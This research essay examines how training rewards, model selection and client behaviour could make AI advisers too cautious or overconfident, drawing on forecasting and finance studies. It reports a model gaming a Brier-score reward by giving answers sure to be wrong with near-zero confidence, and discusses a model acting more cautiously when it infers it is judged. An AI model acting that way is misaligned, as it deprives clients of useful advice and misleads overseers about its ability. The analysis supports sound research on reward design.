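Artinger and colleagues (2019) surveyed managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager chooses an option that he does not consider best for the organisation because it protects him if something goes wrong. Managers admitted to making such decisions. Records of behaviour can't show this, since only the manager knows which option he thought was best.

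But the answers depend on memory and candour, and managers may prefer to think of their caution as good judgement. The definition also does not separate a manager's fear of losing his reputation from his fear of a lawsuit, a formal reprimand or an unpleasant conversation with his superior.

In financial data, concern for reputation is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits. Brown, Wei and Wermers (2014) found in *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* that mutual funds tend to buy shares together after analysts upgrade them and sell together after downgrades. The effect was stronger for downgrades, and among managers with greater career concerns. Brown and his colleagues point out that holding a losing share exposes a manager to lawsuits as well as damage to his reputation. A manager who sells after a downgrade can defend himself against either by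 saying he followed the analysts. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need to compare managers who face different legal risks but have equally secure jobs.

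## Which training rewards would make an AI adviser too cautious?

A surgeon who turns away a frail patient protects a record that will follow him to his next job, but a language model in training has no next job to consider. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim of reinforcement learning for these models as the highest average reward over a set of questions. That calculation doesn't include an estimate of the model's ability unless a developer adds one.

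The distortion from career concerns therefore doesn't arise automatically in training. It depends on an evaluator who assumes that each adviser who gives risky advice has the average confidence of all who give it, whereas a reward computed from a single case doesn't use that average. If a success earns 30 points and a failure loses 10, the expected reward for a model barely persuaded to recommend the risk depends only on its own chance of success.

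An AI adviser can still become too cautious in three ways. Developers may choose a reward that favors caution more than the client's interests warrant. They may train on a good reward but then select the model with the fewest visible failures. Or the model may infer that someone is judging it and respond as a worried human adviser would.

### One choice under five rewards

Suppose the safe option always yields 0, while the risky option has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 10. The risky option is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so a client who cares about average results should take it. The table shows the average reward for each recommendation if the model reports the correct odds.

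| Reward | Safe advice | Risky advice | Better-paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's gain or loss | 0 | 6 | Risky |
| The same, with losses counted three times | 0 | −6 | Safe |
| One point unless the client loses money | 1 | 0.4 | Safe |
| One point if the client makes money | 0 | 0.4 | Risky |
| Minus the Brier score for the recommended option | 0 | −0.24 | Safe |

Only a reward equal to the client's own gain or loss favors the right advice at every level of confidence. Under that reward, risky advice is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 25%. Giving the model a point for avoiding losses would make it too cautious, because safe advice scores better unless success is certain. If it instead earned a point for making money, it would recommend the risky option even with a 1% chance of success.

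That last reward resembles the one developers most often use to train reasoning, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that it encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. It therefore errs towards boldness rather than caution.

Counting losses three times raises the confidence cutoff from 25% to 50%. The cutoff is the size of the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 10/40 before the change and 30/60 after it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relation in a scheme by Kalai and colleagues for deciding when a model should answer a question. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the cutoff the developer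 wants. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore one third for a 25% cutoff and 1 for a 50% cutoff.

Extra weight on losses makes advice too cautious only if the reward weighs losses more heavily than the client does. If a loss of 10 would ruin a client, for example, that client may want a 50% cutoff. Developers can also set the degree of caution directly. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes learning agents that choose between a certain and an uncertain urn, and a single parameter in their training objective makes them avoid risk or seek it.

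Developers could also reintroduce reputational incentives by accident. If they rewarded the model based on a judge's estimate of its ability, made after seeing the advice and the outcome, the model would face the same incentives as a human adviser who cares only about his reputation. If the developers kept refitting the judge to the model's new behaviour, the model's cutoff could keep rising, as in the earlier example, until it gave only safe advice.

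Even a reward based on the client's own gain or loss can teach too much caution if the learner gives up on the risky option early. In the example, the first attempt at the risky option loses money 60% of the time. Someone who then avoids it never finds out that it is worth 6. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect appears even when a bad impression only leads people to sample an option less. Training could go wrong in the same way if early failures made the model recommend the risky option so rarely that later successes seldom corrected the bad impression. Developers can guard against this by making the model keep trying both options during training.

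### Why rewards for accuracy favour predictable options

The Brier score fails in the table even though it is a proper scoring rule. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero when he is certain. He can't lower that expected score if someone else sets the question, but an adviser who picks the option and then forecasts its result can lower it by picking an option that is easy to forecast.

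Training an AI adviser on the Brier score alone would bias it towards options with predictable outcomes, which may be terrible. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 5%. Honest forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.24 for the better treatment and 0.05 for the worse one, and lower scores are better. The adviser would therefore score better by recommending the worse treatment and accurately warning that it will probably fail.

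Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme example in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the bad action scores 1 and the best action scores 1/*m*. This bias will often look like caution, because doing nothing is usually easier to predict than doing something new. The same happens if safe advice leaves no outcome to score and the developer records the missing score as zero, which is the best possible score on the usual Brier scale, where lower is better.

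Language models face a similar choice, because they choose their own answer and then state their confidence in it. Tan and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts. When the reward was the Brier score alone, a three-billion-parameter model almost stopped giving right answers. It got 0.03% of the easy problems in one mathematics collection right, compared with 95% when the reward was correctness. A model can get an almost perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero.

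Adding a point for each right answer can remove this incentive, depending on the weight of the Brier score. With weight *k*, a model that has a chance *p* of being right and says so expects

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

With a weight of 1, the average reward for an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest average reward. With a weight of 2, the average reward is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right then gets −0.08 on average, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence gets 0.

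The next table shows the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter model on questions about texts from which the researchers had removed some of the sources.

| Difficulty | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and double Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model gave up mostly on questions it was least likely to get right, as the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't predict the size of the effect. Doubling the weight made almost no difference on one collection of mathematics questions and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. These were also small models answering questions with known answers, not advising anyone about uncertain events.

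Damani and colleagues proved that the single-weight version rewards both the best answer and honest confidence. In their experiments, it lowered accuracy on questions about texts by about one percentage point and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, lacks this guarantee because it can penalise an honest attempt without limit.

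The incentive to try is still weak when a model is very unsure. At a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt scores only 0.01 more than a deliberate failure. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, calls this a loophole for safe failure and proposes always giving a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. The loophole did little damage in Tan and colleagues' tests, where models trained with the single-weight reward were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

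Tan and colleagues constructed rewards under which a perfectly trained model would report its true confidence. Several penalise overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others do the reverse. Real training is imperfect, and the models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. A developer who uses a harsher penalty for overconfidence may therefore get a model that sounds less sure than it should, even though the reward gives it no reason to lie.

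### Paying with a share of the result

A developer may want both the best recommendation and an honest forecast of its outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which scoring formulas encourage both when the client always follows the recommendation and sees only its outcome. They call a formula for scoring the adviser in this setting a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if the adviser does best by recommending what he thinks is best for the client and forecasting the result honestly. They credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first studying these rules, for problems with two possible outcomes.

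They prove that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's result, so that he gains or loses in proportion to the client. The number of shares can depend on his forecast, but it can never be negative, because a negative number would let him profit from the client's failure.

The simplest version that also rewards an honest forecast lets the adviser announce an expected value *v*. He receives *v* shares and pays *v*²/2 for them. In the example where the risky option is worth 6, he can compare these choices:

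- If he recommends it and honestly announces 6, he expects 6 × 6 − 18 = 18.
- If he recommends it but announces only 2, he expects 2 × 6 − 2 = 10.
- If he recommends it and announces 10, he expects 10 × 6 − 50 = 10.
- If he recommends the safe option and announces 0, he gets nothing.

The reward that combines correctness with a Brier score of weight 1 has the same form. It gives 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence, so a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. Doubling the weight of the Brier score changes this difference to 4*q* − 1. The difference is negative when the stated confidence is below 25%, so the model then earns more if its answer is wrong.

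Shares also have a drawback. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the expected value of the recommended option is the only thing a proper rule can give the adviser a positive reason to reveal. Suppose one option yields 6 for certain and another yields either 30 or −10, with an expected value of 6. No proper rule can reward the adviser more for saying which of the two he is recommending. Adding a bonus for describing the risks accurately brings back the preference for options with predictable results. The expected value is enough to work out the risks when there are only two possible results and everyone knows their values. If those values are 30 and −10, for example, an expected value of 6 implies a 40% chance of gaining 30. Otherwise, a client who particularly fears large losses should have the adviser hold shares in a measure of utility that already counts those losses more heavily.

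### When the client wants a forecast for every option

Some clients would rather see a forecast for each option and choose for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets that provide these forecasts. Traders forecast the result of every option, the client picks one, and the market cancels all payments on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed that this arrangement can reward dishonesty.

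*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The latest forecasts give solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last adviser to speak agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. The market pays him for improving the forecast of whichever option the company chooses.

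If he is honest, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he has nothing to add there. If he falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. He then expects to earn 0.22 points, because his forecast that solar will probably fail is a large improvement.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. If the company follows the forecasts 90% of the time and takes the other option 10% of the time, a score for the unlikely option is multiplied by ten. On average, the adviser scores the same as if the company tried both options, so he can't gain by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if he might mark any of them and gives extra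 weight to those he seldom picks.

A market can provably give a strict reward for honesty about all options only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen. The company must therefore sometimes take an option that it believes is worse. It can do this less often, but then the scores for those options must be multiplied by a larger number. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the client's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

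Developers can accept random choices in a simulation, where a bad one harms nobody. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scores of this kind to train simulated agents. A hospital could hardly give one patient in ten the treatment that looks worse to keep its adviser honest. It could instead ask for a single recommendation and pay with shares, which requires no random choices. It could also score several advisers against one another, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows can work without random choices.

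The difficulty disappears if the outcome reveals how every option would have done. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation by its value to the client given what later happened, whether or not the client followed it. A developer can do this for advice on buying shares, because past prices show what any purchase would have earned. But medical records show only how patients fared under the treatments they received.

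### Keeping the model with fewer failures

When developers choose between versions of a model, or clients decide which one to keep using, their choice depends on which part of the record they look at.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but each case's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Four models estimate each chance correctly and differ only in their cutoffs.

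| Confidence cutoff | Share of risky recommendations that fail | Average gain per case | Average cases until the first failure | Average total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 11.25 | 3.6 | 40 |
| 50% | 25% | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 80% | 10% | 5.2 | 50 | 260 |

The model with a 25% cutoff earns the most per case. A developer who compares failure rates will keep the model with an 80% cutoff, which earns less than half as much. In every 100 cases, the 80% model turns down 55 risky options that the 25% model would recommend, worth 11 each on average.

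Repeated selection makes this worse. If each generation of models varies slightly around the last, and developers always keep the version with the lowest failure rate, the cutoff will climb towards 100%. This can happen even if no model cares about its reputation or has any aim beyond the reward it trained on, because the developers' choice of which versions to keep has the same effect as career concerns.

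A low failure rate isn't good evidence of ability either. Suppose a weaker model's confidence is always between 25% and 75%, with every value equally likely. If it recommends risky options only above 70%, 27.5% of its risky recommendations fail and it earns 1.9 per case. Its failure rate makes it look better than the well-informed model with the 25% cutoff.

In economic models of reputation, advisers can be cautious even when the evaluator reasons perfectly. Here the caution comes from a poor choice of statistic. Developers can instead average the client's gains and losses over all cases, counting safe advice as zero. Because this measures results against the safe option, they don't need to know whether the rejected options would have succeeded.

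However, the average gain takes longer to become reliable. After ten cases, the model with a 25% cutoff will typically have had about three failures and the one with an 80% cutoff none. The expected difference in their average gains is still smaller than its standard error, and it takes about 50 cases per model to reach twice the standard error. If failures are rare and disastrous, it takes many more. A developer in a hurry may therefore judge models by their failures because those show up sooner.

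Selecting models by their gains can favour reckless ones if the test is too short. In a test of one case, the model that always recommends the risky option has a 50% chance of earning 30, compared with 47% for the model with the best cutoff and 18% for the most cautious one. Testing many models and keeping a top scorer resembles the forecasting contests in which advisers gain by exaggerating.

Clients can give a model career incentives by leaving after its first mistake. In the last column of the table, the cautious model earns less per case than the model with the best cutoff but keeps its client about 14 times as long, so its total gain is more than six times as large. Training a model on its total gain from each client would therefore reward extreme caution, even though that total consists entirely of the client's own profit. Training on the gain from each separate case would avoid this.

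### A model that infers it is being judged

A model might also become cautious even if its reward and selection rule are sound. Much of the text language models learn from was written by people who advise others and worry about blame. A model with no reputation to protect could still pick up their habits, such as recommending the conventional option when a failure would be conspicuous.

A more deliberate form of caution would require the model to recognise that someone was assessing it, expect its advice to affect what happened to it afterwards, and tend to act on that expectation. Ordinary training on separate cases doesn't directly reward such foresight, because the reward for one answer doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the model later. Training comes closer to rewarding it directly when a judge scores the model's apparent competence or when clients can leave.

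Experiments could distinguish these causes. If a reward is responsible, changing the payoffs during training should move the cutoff, and different versions of the model trained on the same reward should show similar caution. If selection is responsible, the released model should be more cautious than the average candidate the developers chose from. To test whether a model responds to being judged, researchers could give it the same case twice, with identical odds and payoffs, and say in only one of the prompts that the client will review the model's record. If the model's advice depends only on the client's result, it should be the same both times.

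## What do models trained on real outcomes learn to do?

Researchers have trained language models on how real events turned out. The clearest distortion they found was overconfidence, the opposite of hedging, and it came mainly from a step in how the training program processes rewards. These models only forecast events and don't recommend anything, so the experiments can't show whether training on outcomes would make an AI adviser avoid risky advice.

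The three main experiments use questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

### Three training experiments

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions and later added about 100,000 computer-generated ones. For each question, the model received news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, which is higher when the forecast is closer to the outcome.

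On 1,265 later questions, the best version combined seven forecasts per question and scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 forecasting questions and tested it on 265, all with a market price between 10% and 90% at the forecast date. The model searched the web for its own evidence, through filters meant to remove anything published after that date, and could not see the market price. Its reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it gave no answer.

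The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to almost 100%. Its Brier score of 0.254 was close to the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that costs about twenty times as much to run. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than any model in the comparison, and the crowd scored 0.189.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events. The model also searched for its own evidence, and it forecast each event on several dates before the result was known. The reward was again the negative Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. Most events had more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

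On 230 later events, training raised how often the model's top choice was correct from 41.6% to 50.5% and cut its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.624 with the same tools. On a second set of 343 questions, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd. The probability it gave to the actual outcome was, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

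### Learning to be less sure

The model may have improved by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, and asked several models to forecast from each set.

The articles the trained model found improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement from training therefore came from the probabilities the model reported rather than the articles it found.

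More than half of that advantage remained when the models saw only the question. The untrained model then scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option equal probability. The trained model scored 0.765. This suggests it had partly learned not to sound sure when it knew little, which is a useful kind of caution.

Ye and colleagues' model may also have learned how often events of each type usually happen. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes may sometimes teach a model to do little more than repeat such base rates, which would tell a client roughly what he already knew. Ye and colleagues' model did more than repeat base rates, because its score improved from 0.765 to 0.628 (lower is better) when it could read the articles it had found.

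Afifi and colleagues' model still seems too bold after training. On the 104 questions with a market price between 30% and 70%, it scored 0.274, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Honest, well-calibrated forecasts can't score worse than 0.25 on average. The sample is small enough for chance to explain the difference, but the results show no sign that training made the model hedge too much.

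### How dividing rewards makes a model overconfident

All three experiments used or tested a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In the standard version, the program then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they vary.

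This division can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of an event, and half of the model's answers give 60% while the other half give 80%. Both are equally far from 70%, so they should score equally well.

| Result | Chance | Reward for 60% | Reward for 80% | Advantage of 80% | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 2 |
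| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.8 |

Before the division, the bolder answer gains a little when it is right and loses more when it is wrong, and the two effects cancel. After the division, a success and a failure of the same forecast count equally, so the bolder answer, which is right more often, scores higher on average.

Ye and colleagues derive the probability towards which training pushes the model. Let *q* be the honest probability of an outcome, and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's answers if that outcome occurs. With large groups, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new target for outcome *k* is

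(*q*ₖ/*σ*ₖ) / Σⱼ(*q*ⱼ/*σ*ⱼ)

In the example, *σ* is 0.06 if the event happens and 0.14 if it does not, so the target is 84% instead of 70%. Once the model's answers average 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. This has much the same effect as rewarding correct calls, because the model gains by moving towards certainty in whichever outcome is more likely.

The formula doesn't always predict overconfidence. When there are several possible outcomes, dividing can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Dividing leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards vary by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. Subtracting the group's average doesn't change the target.

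Both experiments that compared the two versions found overconfidence. When Turtel and colleagues used the standard method, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are almost certain, but the model also gave extreme numbers that its own reasoning didn't support. In one case, its reasoning put the probability of an outcome at "almost zero", but it reported exactly zero.

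Ye and colleagues made the same comparison with two proper scoring rules as the reward. With the logarithmic score, the model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, which is worse than before training. With the Brier score as the reward, the figures were 0.673 and 0.763, although more unusable answers explain part of that gap. The share of correct top choices did not differ significantly with either reward, so a developer who measured only that share could have missed the problem.

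### Does longer training push forecasts to extremes?

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that training on outcomes may push forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. They cite Turtel and colleagues, who showed the model each question only once. The extreme forecasts appeared during that single pass and became much rarer when rewards were not divided, so the experiment is evidence against dividing rewards, not against repeated passes.

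Repetition could still produce extreme forecasts in another way. A model that sees a question again may have learned the answer the first time, and it would then earn the most reward by being certain. It might carry that certainty over to new questions, whose answers it hasn't learned. Turtel and colleagues made only a single pass through the training data because they expected repetition to cause severe overfitting, meaning that the model learns the training answers instead of a skill it can use elsewhere.

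If the program divides rewards, longer training does more damage. Ye and colleagues found this by testing versions of the model saved at different stages. The formula predicts this result, since each move towards certainty raises the next target.

Turtel and colleagues also tried penalties for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, well below 39.3%. They made both changes together, so it is hard to say which helped.

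### Learning to explain whatever happened

A reward based on one outcome may also teach a model to argue for that outcome. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of an event. The model writes a balanced answer that ends in 60% and a one-sided answer that ends in 95%. If the event happens, the balanced answer scores −0.16 and the one-sided answer scores almost 0, so training reinforces the one-sided answer.

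Over many such events, the balanced answer earns a higher average reward (−0.24) than the one-sided answer (−0.36), which gets a large penalty in the 40% of cases where the event doesn't happen. But the model has to be trained on enough similar cases to learn this, and some events have few parallels. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen only every four years.

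Xu and colleagues warn that models might learn to rationalise outcomes, but they do not claim to have shown this experimentally. One remedy they discuss is to reward a forecast according to how often events happened in similar situations. This reduces the influence of any one outcome, but the developer has to decide which situations are similar, and small groups of situations give unreliable frequencies.

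A model that had learned this habit would argue persuasively for confident forecasts, which is a different failure from withholding good information. The habit would be hard to detect from the forecasts alone, because a well-argued 95% forecast will often turn out to be right.

### Rewards for correct calls, silence and agreement

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the reward from an earlier system, OpenForecaster. This reward includes a bonus for naming the right outcome. If the model states confidence *u*, a right answer scores 2 − (1 − *u*)² and a wrong one scores −*u*². The model still scores highest on average when it states its confidence honestly. A right answer also scores at least one point more than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by answering wrong on purpose.

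This version was right slightly more often than the untrained model (42.8% versus 41.6%), but its Brier score was worse (0.765 versus 0.731). On the second set of questions, both accuracy and the Brier score improved. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the bonus, because this version trained on different questions, with articles chosen in advance, and stated a probability for only one outcome. Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability evenly among the others.

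The reward for giving no answer affects caution more directly. Under Afifi and colleagues' reward, a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens, so answering is always better than staying silent, which earns 0.55. If silence had earned 0.8, it would have been the better choice whenever the model's honest forecast lay between 28% and 72%. The rise in the answer rate therefore depends on the reward the developers chose for silence, and a higher one could have taught the model not to answer the hardest questions.

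Developers can also reward a model for agreeing with the market price. The price is available long before the outcome, and when similar events are rare, Lee and colleagues expect it to reflect the true probability better than a single result does. But Xu and colleagues point out that prices can reflect herding among traders, and Lee and colleagues note that a model trained only on prices will have difficulty beating the market.

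Some rewards that combine actual outcomes with market prices would discourage correct but unpopular forecasts. Lee and colleagues describe a scheme by Halawi and colleagues that accepts a forecast only if it is within 15 percentage points of the market price, in the direction of the actual outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, a forecast of 70% counts as correct but a forecast of 90% does not, even though 90% was closer to the outcome.

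Lee and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty for distance from the market price. If this penalty were the squared distance and had the same weight as the Brier score, a model whose honest forecast was 80% would score best by reporting 70% when the market stood at 60%. It would shade its forecast towards the consensus as a reputation-minded forecaster does, but because of the penalty rather than reputation. None of the three training experiments used market prices in the reward.

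### Did anyone measure hedging or herding?

None of the three studies tested directly whether models move their forecasts towards 50% or towards the consensus against their own information. Calibration error can't show whether they do, because it treats errors in both directions alike. If events are forecast at 70%, the calibration error is ten points whether they happen 80% or 60% of the time, but the forecasts were too close to 50% in the first case and too far from it in the second.

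Turtel and colleagues came closest to testing forecasts that go against the consensus. They simulated a bet on every test question, buying when the model's forecast was above the market price and selling when it was below. At prices between 40% and 60%, the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the market was very confident, bets against it did no better than chance.

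The model therefore made nearly all its profit on questions where hardly any popular view existed to oppose. This doesn't show that its forecasts were too cautious on other questions, because the simulation bet on every question, however small the gap between the forecast and the market price. Turtel and colleagues did not report how large that gap typically was, which would have shown whether the model disagreed with the market too little or too much.

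Ye and colleagues compared the model's score with the crowd's, but they did not measure how far the model's forecasts were from the crowd's or examine its correct but unpopular forecasts. They also told the model in its instructions that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" would lower its score. If the model hedged little, those instructions may be part of the reason.

Afifi and colleagues examined what happens when models can look up the market price. Every model moved towards the crowd, with Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215 compared with the crowd's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075. The scores of the trained and untrained versions of Qwen both worsened by about 0.04, so there is no sign that training on outcomes made the model depend more on the consensus.

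Following a crowd that knows more is sensible, so this convergence isn't evidence of reputational herding. The test that Bernhardt and his colleagues applied to stock analysts could help distinguish sensible following from herding. Researchers would select the cases in which a model was given the market price and still forecast a higher probability. If those events happened more often than the model forecast, its forecasts were too close to the market.

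Hedging at the last step might also be visible in Afifi and colleagues' records, because the model was supposed to write down a working probability each time it used a tool. In one published example, about a possible meeting between Donald Trump and Iran, the working probability had fallen to 10%, but the model submitted 20%. One case isn't enough to show hedging, and there may have been a good reason for the change. But if submitted forecasts were consistently closer to 50% than the last working probabilities, that would be a sign of hedging.

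### Forecasting is not recommending

Like the election forecaster, none of these models faced chosen-action feedback. The outcome of every event in their training became known regardless of what they predicted, so a vague forecast or a refusal to answer did not hide it.

Ye and colleagues used another 80 resolved events to choose which saved version of the model to keep. They gave unusable answers the worst possible score, so a version could not improve its score by declining hard cases.

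None of the three studies trained a model on the outcomes of its own recommendations or measured how cautious such training would make it. In Turtel and colleagues' trading simulation, a fixed rule turned the model's forecasts into bets after training had finished, so the model did not choose which bets to recommend and the profits did not affect its reward.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with the same market data. Before fees, a contract priced at 60 cents is worth buying if the event has more than a 60% chance of happening. One model could train on the profit or loss from the purchases it recommends, with a reward of zero when it recommends against buying. Another could train on the same reward with an extra penalty for each purchase that loses money. Neither model's training data would include the outcomes of contracts it rejected.

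Contracts resolve even when a model advises against buying them, so the researchers could count the good purchases that each model turned down. If they also asked for a probability each time, they could tell whether a model rejected a contract because its estimate of the odds was wrong or because its threshold for recommending a risk was too high.

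## Do language models follow the consensus and favour caution?

General-purpose language models often shift towards other people's opinions when the prompt includes them, and they may copy one another more readily than people do. There is less evidence that they favour caution. The causes of both tendencies are unclear, and no study has yet linked either to training on outcomes.

Agreeing with the consensus is a fault only if a model gives it more weight than it deserves. The most useful experiments therefore change the opinion stated in the prompt or compare the model's answer with what later happened.

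### Analysts' ratings and forecasts

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked them to rate each share as bullish, neutral or bearish. The first sentence of each report stated the analyst's own rating. The researchers deleted that sentence in a second version and replaced the rating with a false one in a third.

| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating deleted | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with false rating | Most it could agree with false rating by coincidence |
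|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

The last column is derived from the first column of figures. With no rating in the report, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, so it could have given the false rating by coincidence in at most 12.6% of reports. It gave the false rating in 33.5%. The one sentence containing the false rating, in a report of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), therefore changed its answer in at least a fifth of cases. Across all the models, agreement with the false rating averaged 38%, and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

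The analysts' ratings were of little use in this case, although an analyst's opinion is usually somewhat useful and the models had no particular reason to discount it. Hu and Zhao ranked the shares by their market-adjusted return over the next three months and counted the top 30% as bullish, the bottom 30% as bearish and the rest as neutral. By that standard, the analysts were right 33% of the time. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time, and no model's average accuracy reached that level in any version.

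Following the analysts therefore did little to reduce the models' accuracy. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the rating and 33.6% without it. Llama 3 8B did worse without the rating, falling from 33.4% to 27.5%. The experiment is good evidence that a stated opinion influences models, though the evidence that this influence does harm is weak.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' forecasts can move closer to analysts' forecasts while becoming less accurate on average. The study asked 13 models to forecast companies' earnings per share from their quarterly filings, first by naming their own figure and, in a separate version, by adjusting the analysts' average. The instructions for the adjustment version told the models to keep the adjustment near zero unless the filing contained strong evidence. In that version, 59.5% of forecasts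 fell inside the range of the analysts' own forecasts, up from 41.1%, but the average error against actual earnings was larger.

Both versions of the prompt included the analysts' average, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of showing models the consensus. When models could name their own figure, they gave one outside the analysts' range 59% of the time, despite being given the average.

It is also unclear whether the consensus caused the larger errors. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, so a model that kept the consensus unchanged would have done fairly well. But when the models started from the consensus, only one of the 13 beat the median analyst more than half the time. Some models also adjusted mostly downwards and others mostly upwards, so they may have adjusted badly instead of following the consensus too closely.

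One result suggests that models lose independent information when they start from the consensus. They beat the median analyst about as often as they did without it, but they beat the best analyst 7 percentage points less often.

### What is a model's disagreement worth?

Following the consensus would be sensible if a model's independent opinions were worthless. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, for 150 yes-or-no questions at five dates each. The models couldn't see the prices, so the study can't show whether they follow a visible consensus, but it does show what they would give up by following one.

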